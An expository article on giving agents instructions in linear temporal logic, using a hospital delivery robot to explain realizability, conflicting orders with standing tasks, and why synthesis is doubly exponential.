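# When computing what an instruction means is intractable, and what agents should do then

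## How is an instruction written as a formula?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. Engineers use it mainly to state what a program or machine must do, and some researchers also use it to instruct artificial agents such as robots. Because an LTL instruction has an exact meaning, it is an exact question whether the agent can carry it out in every situation it may meet without breaking its safety rules or earlier commitments. A computer with unlimited time would always find the answer, but in the worst case the computation takes far longer than any agent could wait. The agent must then use resource-bounded interpretation, which means using less time or memory than an exact answer needs to decide what to do about an instruction.

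In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) introduced this kind of logic to the checking of programs. The classical approach to correctness compared a program's final output with its input, but an operating system has no final output because it has to keep running and responding to requests. Pnueli singled out two kinds of property, invariance (something holds throughout the run) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows). The correctness of an operating system can then be stated as the eventuality that if a request arrives, the system at some point grants it. Pnueli remarked that the framework also covered programs that drive robots, though the paper's examples all came from programming.

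Researchers later used linear temporal logic (LTL) to give instructions to agents. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward) to train agents to follow LTL instructions, including ones they had not seen in training. They wanted a formal language because its meaning is unambiguous and because it builds long instructions from short ones, which lets a program generate training examples in bulk. In *Giving Instructions in Linear Temporal Logic*, Gutierrez, Kraus and colleagues (2022) added safety requirements that no instruction may override. They also defined a range of readings of the same instruction, which differ in what the agent may give up to carry it out.

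### Traces and operators

Writing an order in LTL starts with a vocabulary, a finite list of propositions that are true or false at any moment and that the agent can detect. For a smart home, Vaezipoor and colleagues suggest events such as opening the living-room window or turning on the stove. Time runs in discrete steps. A trace is the record of which propositions are true at each step of one run of the agent and its surroundings, and in LTL a trace goes on for ever. (For tasks that end there is a variant, LTLf, with finite traces; *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) is a recent example of work on it.)

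Formulas combine propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if ... then) and ↔ (if and only if), and four operators for time.

| Operator | True at a given step if | Order to a delivery robot | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ, "next" | φ is true at the following step | "Be in the corridor at the next step" | X inCorridor |
| G φ, "always" | φ is true now and at every later step | "Never enter the operating theatre" | G ¬inTheatre |
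| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true now or at some later step | "Go to ward B" | F atB |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | "Stay in the corridor until the door opens" | inCorridor U doorOpen |

Only "next" and "until" are strictly necessary. Write w for a trace, and "w, i ⊨ φ" for "φ is true at step i of w", counting from step 0. The definitions are then:

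- w, i ⊨ p if the proposition p is true at step i;
- w, i ⊨ X φ if w, i+1 ⊨ φ;
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step j ≥ i with w, j ⊨ ψ, and w, k ⊨ φ at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, because φ always holds if it never fails. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

Nesting the operators can express instructions with more structure. F atA ∧ F atB means "visit both wards, in either order", while F(atA ∧ F atB) means "visit A, and visit B at the same step or later". GF doorOpen means that at every step, the door is open then or at some later step, so it is open infinitely often.

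A finite part of a run is enough to decide some formulas but not others. One visit to ward B makes F atB true, whatever happens afterwards, and one step inside the theatre makes G ¬inTheatre permanently false. But no finite part of a run can determine whether GF doorOpen is true. Vaezipoor and colleagues faced this problem when they turned formulas into rewards. Their agent receives +1 once a run has satisfied the instruction, −1 once the run has violated it, and 0 otherwise, so an instruction like GF doorOpen always earns 0, which gives the agent no useful signal.

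### A delivery robot

Take a hospital delivery robot that serves two wards, A and B, from a corridor. Ward B lies behind a door that the robot cannot open. The robot has one safety requirement, a background rule that no instruction may override: never enter the operating theatre, G ¬inTheatre. It also has a standing task, which is an instruction it accepted earlier and still has to carry out: answer every call from ward A, or

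G(callA → F atA).

This formula has the same form as Pnueli's requirement for operating systems. A formula constrains only what its author wrote into it, and this one sets no deadline, so an answer after a year would count. A robot could also satisfy it by driving to ward A and staying there forever, since that would answer every call.

Now a nurse gives a new order: go to ward B, F atB. To judge the order one needs the floor plan in the same language. Suppose that the robot starts in the corridor, is in one place at a time, and can make any journey within a single step, except that it can pass into or out of ward B only in a step in which the door is open:

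(atB → doorOpen) ∧ G((atB ↔ X atB) ∨ X doorOpen).

The left-hand part covers the first step. The rest means that, from each step to the next, either the robot stays on the same side of the door or the door is open. Without this rule, F atB would be trivially easy to satisfy, because a program looking for a solution could just set atB to true.

### Who controls what

The robot decides where it goes, but not whether ward A calls or whether the door is open. Every specification of this kind therefore splits the propositions into those the agent controls (here the robot's position) and those the environment controls (here callA and doorOpen). The environment is everything outside the agent's control. The theory treats it as an opponent that may make any allowed move, even though a hospital door has no intentions, because a plan that succeeds against such an opponent succeeds however the door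 behaves. Piterman (2022), in *Reactive Synthesis*, explains to students that the aim is to exercise control so that uncontrollable events do no damage.

A strategy is a rule that fixes the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. Let I be the set of the environment's propositions and O the set of the agent's, and write 2^I and 2^O for all the ways of setting them true or false. In the form that *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) gives it, a strategy is a function

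σ: (2^I)⁺ → 2^O,

where (2^I)⁺ stands for all non-empty finite sequences of observations. This is a large object. The robot's two uncontrolled propositions allow four different observations per step, so after ten steps there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible histories, and σ has to supply an action for each. Fortunately the agent need not remember its whole history. Filiot, Jin and Raskin, in *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis*, cite a result that whenever some strategy works for an LTL formula, a strategy with finitely many memory states works too. A machine of this sort, which reads an input at each step, gives an output and updates its state, is a Mealy machine.

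In the function above, the environment moves first in each step, and the robot acts after observing whether the door opens and whether ward A calls. In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), the agent also responds to the environment's move, and in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), the agent's strategy needs at least one observation before it produces an action. Filiot and colleagues instead let the agent move first, and note that all their techniques carry over easily to the other order.

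The techniques carry over, but the result for a particular formula may change. If the robot had to commit to entering ward B before it knew whether the door was open, the door could be shut at every attempt and open at all other times, and the robot would never get in without breaking the door rule. Anyone who takes a formula from one paper to another has to check the order of moves and perhaps shift a "next" operator.

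### Satisfiable and realizable

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. The nurse's order is satisfiable together with everything else the robot has to respect, because all of it holds on a trace where the door is open and the robot visits ward B and then drives to A. A formula is realizable if some strategy makes it true whatever the environment does. The order is not realizable, because if the door stays shut forever, no strategy gets the robot into ward B. The two properties differ because we can choose the environment's actions as well as the robot's when we look for a satisfying trace, but the robot controls only its own actions.

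This confusion appeared in early research. Piterman recounts that in 1984 two pairs of researchers, Emerson and Clarke, and Manna and Wolper, proposed building programs from temporal formulas by reducing the task to satisfiability, which ignored the opponent. Pnueli and Rosner later accounted for the opponent and showed that deciding realizability for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, a level of difficulty explained below.

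A subtler failure occurs when an instruction requires the robot to know the future. Suppose the robot has a lamp and must light it in the first step if and only if ward A will ever call, written lamp ↔ F callA. Every possible future has a correct lamp setting, so no behaviour of the environment rules out success the way a jammed door does. But a strategy must choose each action from the past alone, and no such strategy works here because the robot must set the lamp before it can know whether ward A will call. Piterman uses an abstract version of this example to make the point that a strategy cannot be clairvoyant.

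Whether a formula is realizable depends on which propositions the system controls and which the environment controls. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates realizability with the formula G(r ↔ X g), which requires the system to grant a request r one step later and to grant nothing otherwise. This is realizable when the environment controls r and the system controls g, since the system only has to remember whether a request came in the previous step. The printed example mistakenly assigns r to the system and g to the environment. The formula is then unrealizable, because after the system sets r, the environment can set g the other way in the next step.

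An unrealizable order often becomes realizable under an assumption, a condition on the environment under which the agent must comply. Filiot and colleagues give a minimal example. The formula p U q is unrealizable if the environment controls q, because q may never become true, but the agent can realize F q → (p U q) by keeping p true throughout. "Stay in the corridor until the door opens" has the form p U q, which requires the door to open eventually, so the robot cannot guarantee it as written.

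For the nurse's order the natural assumption is GF doorOpen. Alongside the door rule, the robot then has to guarantee

G ¬inTheatre ∧ (GF doorOpen → (G(callA → F atA) ∧ F atB)),

and three memory states are enough to do so. The robot waits in the corridor until the door is open and enters ward B; it waits there until the door is open again and leaves for ward A; and it stays at A from then on. The weaker assumption F doorOpen would not do. It gets the robot into ward B, but the door might then stay shut for ever while ward A calls.

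Two details of that formula are easy to get wrong. The safety requirement, G ¬inTheatre, has to stay outside the implication. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if the requirement were inside, the formula would allow the robot to go through the operating theatre when the door jams. The standing task of answering ward A did have to move inside. Before the nurse spoke, the robot could guarantee that it would answer ward A whatever the door did. No strategy can guarantee this and also visit ward B whenever the door opens infinitely often, because the door may jam while the robot is in ward B. The new order is therefore compatible with the old one only if the old one becomes conditional on the door opening infinitely often, and the formula F atB doesn't specify whether the nurse meant to ask for that.

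### Three jobs under one name

"Interpreting an instruction" can mean at least three tasks, one of which is translating the words into a formula. "Go to ward B" became F atB above, but a nurse might mean "go there and stay", which is FG atB. Someone who tells a robot to wait until the door opens probably does not mean to make the robot responsible for getting it open. Later steps cannot correct a mistranslation, because even a perfect algorithm analyzes only the formula it is given.

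Another job is deciding whether the formula is realizable, which is a yes-or-no question, and the last is constructing a strategy if it is. Synthesis covers both. SYNTCOMP, the main competition for synthesis tools, has separate tracks for realizability and synthesis. Křetínský and colleagues explain that an entry in the realizability track only has to determine whether a suitable system exists, while an entry in the synthesis track must also produce an implementation. An agent that knows only that a formula is realizable can accept the order, but it still needs a strategy to carry it out.

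Model checking, a different and easier task, tests whether a given strategy satisfies a given formula on all its traces. Simulation tries only some runs and may miss one that violates the formula. If someone proposes the lazy strategy of parking at ward A, model checking confirms that it satisfies the standing task but fails F atB. Model checking does not determine whether a better strategy exists, which is the question an agent faces when an order arrives.

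### Automata

Algorithms for these jobs rarely work on the formula directly. They translate it into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace step by step and changes state according to what is true at each step. Two states are enough for F atB, "not yet" and "done", and the automaton accepts a trace if it reaches "done". The standing task could also use two states, "nothing pending" and "call pending". A call without a visit leads to "call pending", and a visit to ward A leads back to "nothing pending". Since the trace never ends, there is no final state to check, so this automaton accepts a trace if the run is in "nothing pending" infinitely often. An automaton is deterministic if its state and the current step leave at most one possible next state, and nondeterministic if there may be several. Nondeterministic automata can be much smaller, but a strategy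 has to act before later steps determine which of the possible next states was the right one, and handling this adds a lot of computation.

### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory the best algorithm needs grows with the length n of the input, taking the worst input of each length. For orders in LTL, n is roughly the length of the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out the standard classes. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps, and computer scientists widely equate P with the feasible problems. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The usual example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a propositional formula true. PSPACE contains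 the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no separate limit on time, including satisfiability and model checking for LTL. EXPTIME allows 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p, which is enough to decide who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board. 2EXPTIME allows 2^(2^p(n)) steps.

Each of these classes contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. The exponential columns of the table use the simplest polynomial, p(n) = n.

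| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | 2^(2ⁿ) steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

At a billion steps per second, running the number of steps in the right-hand column takes about four seconds for n = 5 and about 585 years for n = 6. Faster hardware barely helps when growth is this fast. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that EXPTIME is smaller than 2EXPTIME, so a 2EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

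These grades don't always match how hard a problem is in practice. An algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible but is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some problems with exponential worst cases, including the propositional one, can be solved in polynomial time on average or on large families of inputs that people care about.

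## Why can one instruction mean several things?

The formula F atB requires the robot to visit ward B but doesn't specify whether it may neglect ward A to do so. The nurse may not have considered this. Gutierrez and colleagues define a range of readings that fills this gap.

Gutierrez and colleagues write both the instruction, Υ, and the safety requirements as LTL formulas. The agent's actions have costs, and it has to stay within a budget. On the most cautious reading, the agent carries out Υ "only if you can do so with everything else remaining unchanged". On the least cautious, the instruction means "drop everything and get this done". They define each reading by a precondition and a postcondition, as programmers do when specifying code. The precondition states what must be true when the instruction arrives for it to take effect, and the postcondition states what must be true afterwards.

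### An order that conflicts with an earlier one

Suppose the robot has just arrived in ward B, and the nurse there tells it, "Stay at B until released." Suppose also that the staff have permanently propped the door open, so we can ignore it. The robot still has its safety requirement, G ¬inTheatre, and its standing task of answering ward A, G(callA → F atA).

Like the earlier order to wait for the door, atB U released would require something the robot cannot ensure, here a release. The nurse presumably means something weaker:

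(atB U released) ∨ G atB.

This allows the robot to stay in ward B forever if no release comes. Taken alone, the order is easy to guarantee, since the robot only has to stay where it is. But no strategy can guarantee both the order and the standing task, because ward A may call and the nurse may never release the robot. The robot would then have to either leave the call unanswered or break the order. The two formulas are satisfiable together, because on some traces the release comes at the next step, but they are not realizable together.

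### The two ends of the range

S is all the safety requirements joined by "and", and T₁, ..., T_k are the standing tasks. The conditions below illustrate one natural way to make the two ends precise. Gutierrez and colleagues' definitions may differ in detail.

- **Strictest reading.** The precondition is that some strategy within the budget realizes S ∧ T₁ ∧ ... ∧ T_k ∧ Υ. The postcondition is that the agent follows such a strategy and Υ joins the standing tasks. If the precondition fails, the agent refuses and carries on as before.
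- **Most demanding reading.** The precondition is only that some strategy within the budget realizes S ∧ Υ. The postcondition is that the agent follows such a strategy and Υ is the one task it has left.

Under the strictest reading, the robot refuses to stay in ward B and keeps answering ward A. Under the most demanding reading, it stays in ward B, stops answering ward A, and still keeps out of the operating theatre.

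Even an agent that drops everything will refuse some orders. "Fetch the trolley from the theatre" requires F inTheatre, which contradicts the safety requirement, so the robot refuses it under both readings. If someone had translated the nurse's order to stand still as atB U released, the robot would refuse that too under both readings, because the formula requires a release and the robot cannot guarantee one.

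Whether an urgent order can override a rule depends on which list the rule is on. The framework doesn't restrict safety requirements to prohibitions, so the hospital could enter "answer every call from ward A" as one. The robot would then refuse to stay in ward B even if the nurse told it to drop everything. If the hospital entered an important precaution as a standing task, the first urgent order could remove it. Whoever sorts the rules into the two lists therefore partly decides in advance how the robot will respond to a nurse's orders.

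The strictest precondition also has to account for the old tasks and the new one starting at different times. If ward A called just before the nurse spoke, the robot still has to visit it, but a formula evaluated only from the present step onwards would miss that call. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026), which studies tasks that end, requires the new strategy to satisfy the original goal over the whole run, including what has already happened, and the new goal from the present step on.

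### Costs and the budget

A resource budget can make an otherwise compatible order conflict with a robot's standing task. Suppose the robot is parked at ward A, each journey uses one unit of battery, and waiting uses none. The nurse asks it to visit ward B. With two units left, the robot can go to B and return to A, so it can continue its standing task. With one unit left, it would be stranded in ward B and unable to answer the next call from ward A. Under the strictest reading, the robot accepts the order in the first case and refuses it in the second, although the formulas and the floor plan are the same.

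An LTL trace never ends, so we must also decide what the budget covers. If it covers the whole run and every journey uses some of it, no finite budget is enough for a robot that must alternate between two wards forever. One remedy is to let the agent recharge. In *Publications*, Perelli summarizes a 2024 model by several of the same researchers, in which an action can use energy or restore it. Each agent starts with an energy allowance and can perform an action only if it has enough energy.

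### Readings in between

Most people would probably want the robot to do something between refusing the order and forgetting ward A. The two middle rows of this table give possible readings of this kind, which do not come from Gutierrez and colleagues.

| Reading | The robot accepts if it can guarantee | Ward A's calls in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every task | S, Υ and all standing tasks | The robot refuses the order and keeps answering |
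| Suspend what conflicts | S, Υ and the standing tasks, with the conflicting one conditional on release | It answers them after its release |
| Drop as few tasks as possible | S and Υ | It drops the only standing task |
| Drop everything | S and Υ | It drops the only standing task |

The second row replaces the standing task with F released → G(callA → F atA). The robot can guarantee both this and the order by waiting in ward B, driving to ward A when the nurse releases it, and parking there. Its arrival answers any call that came in during the wait. If the nurse never releases it, calls from ward A go unanswered, but the robot has not violated any formula.

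The third and fourth readings, in the last two rows, have the same precondition, so the robot accepts the same orders under both. They differ only in which standing tasks remain afterwards, so they are equivalent when the robot has only one. If it has ten, it might lose one under the third reading and all ten under the fourth.

*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) applies an idea related to these middle readings to designing controllers. It divides a specification into a hard formula and several soft ones. The algorithm must first determine whether any system satisfies the hard formula and, if so, construct one with the highest score on the soft formulas that any such system can achieve. For the robot, S and Υ would be hard and the standing tasks soft.

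The soft formulas must, however, be built from safety formulas, which are formulas that any violating trace already violates after finitely many steps. "Answer every call from ward A" is not a safety formula, because a visit could always still come later. To make it one and use this method, the hospital would have to set a deadline, such as ten steps, which it may well want anyway.

"Everything else remaining unchanged" can mean that the agent must keep its tasks or that it must keep its current way of carrying them out. A robot parked at ward A with a full battery can visit ward B without failing its standing task, but it has to change its plan to do so. If the plan must not change, the only question is whether it already satisfies Υ, which is a model-checking problem.

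An intermediate rule would let the agent change its plan, but as little as possible. Perelli, Gaillard and Patrizi (2023) study a version of this problem for reachability games, in which a player wins by reaching a target state. They show that finding the fewest changes that turn a losing strategy into a winning one is NP-complete, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm that may make more changes than necessary. But an agent that starts from LTL instructions would first have to build the game, which may be enormous.

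### Counting the checks

The strictest reading and the most demanding one each need one realizability check, but the reading that drops as few tasks as possible can need many more. With k standing tasks, the agent could keep any of 2^k sets of tasks, which is 8 sets for three tasks, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. A naive search tests each set together with S and Υ, and a single test is 2EXPTIME-complete. Testing tasks only in pairs can miss conflicts. If the battery allows only two more deliveries, the agent can make any two of three requested deliveries, but not all three.

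De Giacomo and colleagues warn that finding a "maximal realizable subset" of an agent's goals may mean trying exponentially many combinations. Whether it does depends on what "maximal" means. If it only means that the agent could not put back any task it has dropped, then k checks are enough once the agent knows that S ∧ Υ is realizable. The agent goes through the old tasks one at a time and keeps each one that is realizable together with everything kept so far. It never has to reconsider a dropped task, because adding tasks cannot make a set easier to realize.

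The resulting set may not be the largest compatible one. Suppose the battery has two units to spare after the new order, a delivery to the pharmacy uses two units, and deliveries to two nearby wards use one each. An agent that considers the pharmacy first keeps that delivery and drops the other two, but the largest compatible set consists of the two ward deliveries.

If the agent wants the largest compatible set of tasks and learns only "yes" or "no" from each check, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. Suppose there are twenty standing tasks, any nine of them are compatible with the new order, and no eleven are. To find out whether any set of ten is compatible, the agent may have to test all 184,756 such sets.

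The search for a largest set is in 2EXPTIME, just like a single check, despite the extra work. An input of length n can list at most n tasks, so the search multiplies the time by at most 2ⁿ, and 2ⁿ times 2^(2^p(n)) is at most 2^(2^q(n)) for some polynomial q. The extra work would still matter to an agent, because if one check took a second, a million would take about twelve days.

De Giacomo and colleagues suggest instead ranking all the goals by priority and keeping the highest-ranking ones that are jointly realizable. The agent can work down the list with one check per goal. If it only needs to know how far it can go before the first conflict, it can use binary search, which takes at most five checks for twenty goals.

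A ranking can also express many of the readings. The strictest reading puts the new order at the bottom of the list, so the agent accepts it only when it is compatible with everything above it. If the order goes to the top, the agent accepts it whenever S allows and then keeps whatever old tasks still fit. But the hospital would have to draw up the ranking, and the words "Stay at B until released" don't show where that order belongs.

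### Why the words do not determine the reading

The preconditions make this problem different from ordinary ambiguity. When someone says "bank", a listener can usually tell from the conversation whether they mean a river bank or a financial one. But even a listener who knows that the nurse means "only if nothing else suffers" does not know whether the robot should stay. That depends on whether a strategy exists for carrying out the order and all the standing tasks together, which in turn depends on facts the nurse did not mention and may not know, such as the calls from ward A, the door and the battery. The robot has to solve a realizability problem to find out what the order requires.

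Many agents never do this computation. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that mainstream methods for programming agents with beliefs, desires and intentions do not ensure that an agent can still achieve all its goals together. Such an agent can accept the nurse's order, keep ward A on its list and discover the conflict only when ward A calls.

An instruction can also be ambiguous when an agent combines skills it has learned by trial and reward. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch linen while avoiding the stairs, and to fetch medicine while avoiding the lobby. If someone asks for linen or medicine, it is unclear whether the robot must avoid both places or only the one for the errand it chooses. In *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, Leahy, Mann and Serlin define two meanings for safety constraints in combined tasks, show how to enforce either, and analyze the trade-offs between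 them.

### Who chooses the reading?

A speaker's intention does not seem to depend on what is feasible. A nurse who says "if you have a moment" and a nurse who says "now, whatever you are doing" have chosen different readings before anyone has computed anything. This is compatible with the semantics, because the speaker chooses the reading and feasibility determines what the agent should do under that reading.

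The harder case is a nurse who has no view about ward A, perhaps because nobody mentioned the standing task. The robot then has no intended reading to discover. If the robot explained the conflict, the nurse would probably form a view based on what was feasible, such as whether another robot could cover ward A or how soon the release was likely to come. So feasibility can affect what the speaker intends, but only once somebody has told the speaker about it.

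The robot also can't infer from the conflict that the nurse wants it to drop ward A. In lecture slides on agents, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe what philosophers call the side-effect or "package deal" problem. Someone may intend to go to the dentist, and believe it will hurt, without intending to suffer pain. Similarly, a nurse could know that ward A will go unanswered without intending that. The analogy doesn't show that the robot should refuse, because the dentist's patient does accept the pain. The robot needs to know whether the nurse accepts the consequence and has the authority to accept it on ward A's behalf, but an LTL formula does not record who gave the order.

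If the speaker does not choose a reading, the system needs a default. One argument for the strictest reading is that a refusal leaves every earlier commitment in place, and the nurse can repeat the order more forcefully. Wooldridge and colleagues also quote the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that once a person intends to do something, "the matter is settled", and they normally need not keep weighing the pros and cons. An agent that reopened its commitments whenever a new order arrived would be hard to rely on. But the strictest reading gives priority to whoever spoke first, so a standing order to water the plants could block an emergency order. The most demanding reading has a similar problem, because it gives priority to whoever spoke last, regardless of importance.

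There is little research on how to make this choice. De Giacomo and colleagues can detect a conflict, but they leave resolving it to future work. Sapienza University of Rome's repository lists no Scopus citations for the paper by Gutierrez and colleagues.

The agent could also pass the choice to a person. Wooldridge and colleagues describe adjustable autonomy, in which an agent hands decisions to a higher authority when this is beneficial. The robot could tell the nurse that ward A may go unanswered and ask whether to stay. But to know when to ask, it must first detect the conflict, which requires the same realizability check as the strictest reading. If it asked about every order, it would avoid this check, but the nurse would have to work out the conflicts.

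## How hard is it to decide whether an instruction can be obeyed?

Under every reading above, the robot has to run at least one realizability check before it can safely accept an order. The check takes in the order together with the safety requirements, the floor plan and any standing tasks protected under that reading, so F atB may be a small part of a long formula. The worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the whole formula.

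### From Church's problem to LTL

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that takes a logical description of how a circuit should respond to its inputs and either constructs such a circuit or reports that none exists. The inputs arrive in an endless stream, and the circuit must produce each output without knowing later inputs. As Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment chooses the inputs, then the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the infinite sequence of choices satisfies the specification. Büchi and Landweber proved that an algorithm can always determine who wins, and that a system that can win can do so with finite memory.

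Their algorithm was impractically slow. The specifications were formulas of a logic called S1S, which can refer to moments and to sets of moments. The algorithm builds an automaton from the formula piece by piece, and each negation can make the automaton exponentially larger. With enough nesting, the growth exceeds any fixed number of stacked exponentials, which complexity theorists call "nonelementary". Larry Stockmeyer discussed this translation in a 1974 thesis and predicted that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed".

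S1S can express everything that LTL can, so Büchi and Landweber's result already covered LTL. Vardi, in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, says that Pnueli and Rosner contributed "better algorithms". Their 1989 paper, *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, brought the time down to doubly exponential. It built on Vardi and Wolper's 1983 translation from LTL to automata and Safra's 1988 method for making automata deterministic. Vardi credits Rosner with proving in 1990 that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

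### From a formula to a game

The classical algorithm first translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. Each state stands for a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, after a call from ward A, the set contains F atA until the robot gets there. A formula of length n has at most about n subformulas, so the automaton has 2^O(n) states, where O(n) means at most a constant times n.

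The algorithm then makes this automaton deterministic. If traces were finite, it could just track the set of states the automaton might be in, which turns N states into at most 2^N. On infinite traces, it must also establish whether any single run keeps returning to accepting states, so Safra's method arranges the sets in trees. The result also needs a different acceptance condition, because deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. A parity automaton gives each state a number called its rank and accepts a trace if the lowest rank that occurs infinitely often is even.

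Piterman bounds the size of the deterministic automaton at the order of (N!)² states and 2N ranks. (N!)² is about 1.6 billion for N = 8 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ for N = 16. Actual automata are often smaller than this bound, but they can still be very large. Vardi cites a nine-state automaton whose deterministic version had 1,059,057 states.

Finally, the algorithm turns the parity automaton into a game. In each round, the environment sets its propositions, the robot sets its own, and the automaton changes state. The algorithm works backwards to find the winning region, the set of positions from which the robot can guarantee success.

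For the nurse's original order, F atB, the region starts with the positions in which the robot has reached ward B. Another position is added if, for every choice the environment can make, the robot has a reply that leads into the region. The corridor does not qualify, because the environment can keep the door shut, and then no allowed move leads into ward B. The region stops growing without including the robot's starting position, so the order is unrealizable. Solving a parity game requires several such computations nested inside one another.

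| Step | Result | Size or time for a formula of length n |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the formula | Nondeterministic Büchi automaton | 2^O(n) states |
| Determinize | Parity automaton | 2^(2^O(n)) states and 2^O(n) ranks |
| Solve the game | Winning region and, if there is one, a strategy | 2^(2^O(n)) steps |

Solving the game does not add a third exponential. A game with m positions and k ranks takes at most about m^k steps to solve, where m is 2^(2^O(n)) and k is 2^O(n). Raising m to the power k multiplies the exponent 2^O(n) by k, and the product is still 2^O(n), so m^k is still 2^(2^O(n)). *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) accordingly attributes one exponential to the translation and the other to determinization.

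### Why the automaton has to be deterministic

Suppose the door of ward B starts open, may shut once for a single step, and otherwise stays open. Every trace satisfies FG doorOpen ("from some point on, the door is always open"), so a robot given this instruction cannot fail.

A nondeterministic Büchi automaton for this formula has two states, "waiting" and "committed". It can move from "waiting" to "committed" at any step, but after that the door must be open at every step. It accepts if it stays in "committed" forever. Every trace on which the door eventually stays open has a successful run, which commits once the door will not shut again.

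In a game, one of the players has to choose when to commit. If the robot commits before the door has shut, the environment shuts it. If the robot waits for the door to shut, the environment leaves it open forever, and the robot never commits. Giving the choice to the environment doesn't help, since the environment can then refuse to commit. The robot therefore loses the game even though it cannot fail the instruction. Piterman uses an example with this structure, and Vardi attributes the mismatch to the fact that nondeterministic automata have perfect foresight while strategies have none.

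A deterministic parity automaton solves the problem without prediction. It has a state for "shut" with rank 1 and a state for "open" with rank 2. If the door shuts only finitely often, the lowest rank that occurs infinitely often is 2, and the automaton accepts.

*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) names determinization as the main reason LTL synthesis has been hard to make as efficient as model checking. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) avoids Safra's trees by first rewriting the formula into a normal form, which may be exponentially longer, and then handling its components with automata for finite traces. Software can shrink those automata to their smallest equivalent form, which can greatly speed up synthesis, but the worst case is still doubly exponential.

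### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

The proof of the lower bound shows that a short LTL formula can describe a very long computation. It uses alternating Turing machines, in which two players choose the machine's steps, one trying to make the machine accept its input and the other trying to prevent this. With a tape of exponential length, these machines can solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME.

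For a machine of this kind with 2^n cells of tape, the formula requires the agent to write out the computation one cell per step, copying the whole tape again after each move of the machine. The agent chooses the moves of the player who wants acceptance, and the environment chooses the opponent's. The agent satisfies the formula if it writes out an accepting state without having made a mistake.

The difficulty is catching mistakes. Each cell has to agree with the corresponding part of the previous copy, about 2^n steps back, and a formula that used "next" operators to span this distance would be exponentially long. So the agent labels every cell with an n-bit address, and the environment may challenge a cell just after the agent writes it. The formula then requires only that cell to agree with the cells around the same address in the previous copy. Comparing two addresses takes about n short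 conditions. Since the agent cannot predict which cell the environment will challenge, it has to write all of them correctly.

The resulting formula is short and is realizable exactly when the machine accepts. A fast test for realizability would therefore let us quickly solve every problem in 2EXPTIME, which is impossible.

Alternating machines with a shorter tape give a weaker lower bound for simpler formulas. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) uses machines with a polynomial-length tape to show that realizability is EXPTIME-hard even for some formulas of the form α ∧ Gψ, where α is a starting condition and ψ must always hold.

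### An order that takes 2^1024 states

An ordinary-looking order can also force the agent to have an enormous strategy. Suppose every trolley in the hospital has a tag of n bits. At each step one trolley passes the robot, which reads the tag as the propositions b₁, ..., bₙ. At some point a nurse may ask whether the trolley now passing has passed before, and the robot has to answer correctly. To write this order in LTL, let "match" abbreviate

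¬ask ∧ (b₁ ↔ (¬ask U (ask ∧ b₁))) ∧ ... ∧ (bₙ ↔ (¬ask U (ask ∧ bₙ))).

At a step before the question, "match" is true if the tag at that step is the same as the tag at the time of the question. The order is then

F ask → ((¬ask U (ask ∧ yes)) ↔ (¬ask U match)).

The formula means that if the nurse ever asks a question, the robot answers yes to the first one if and only if an earlier tag matches. The formula's length grows only linearly with n.

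To carry out this order, the robot needs to remember which tags it has seen and nothing else. If two sequences of trolleys contain different sets of tags, some tag appears in only one of them. A question about that tag has a different correct answer after each sequence, so the robot must be in a different memory state after each. There are 2^n possible tags and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of tags, so every strategy for the order needs at least that many states, which is 2^1024 for ten-bit tags.

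In *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, Kupferman and Rosenberg (2010) used formulas about repeated words to settle how large deterministic automata for LTL can get. Earlier work had shown that a formula of length n may require 2^(2^(c√n)) states for some constant c. They raised this lower bound to 2^(2^(cn)), which matches the upper bound apart from the constant.

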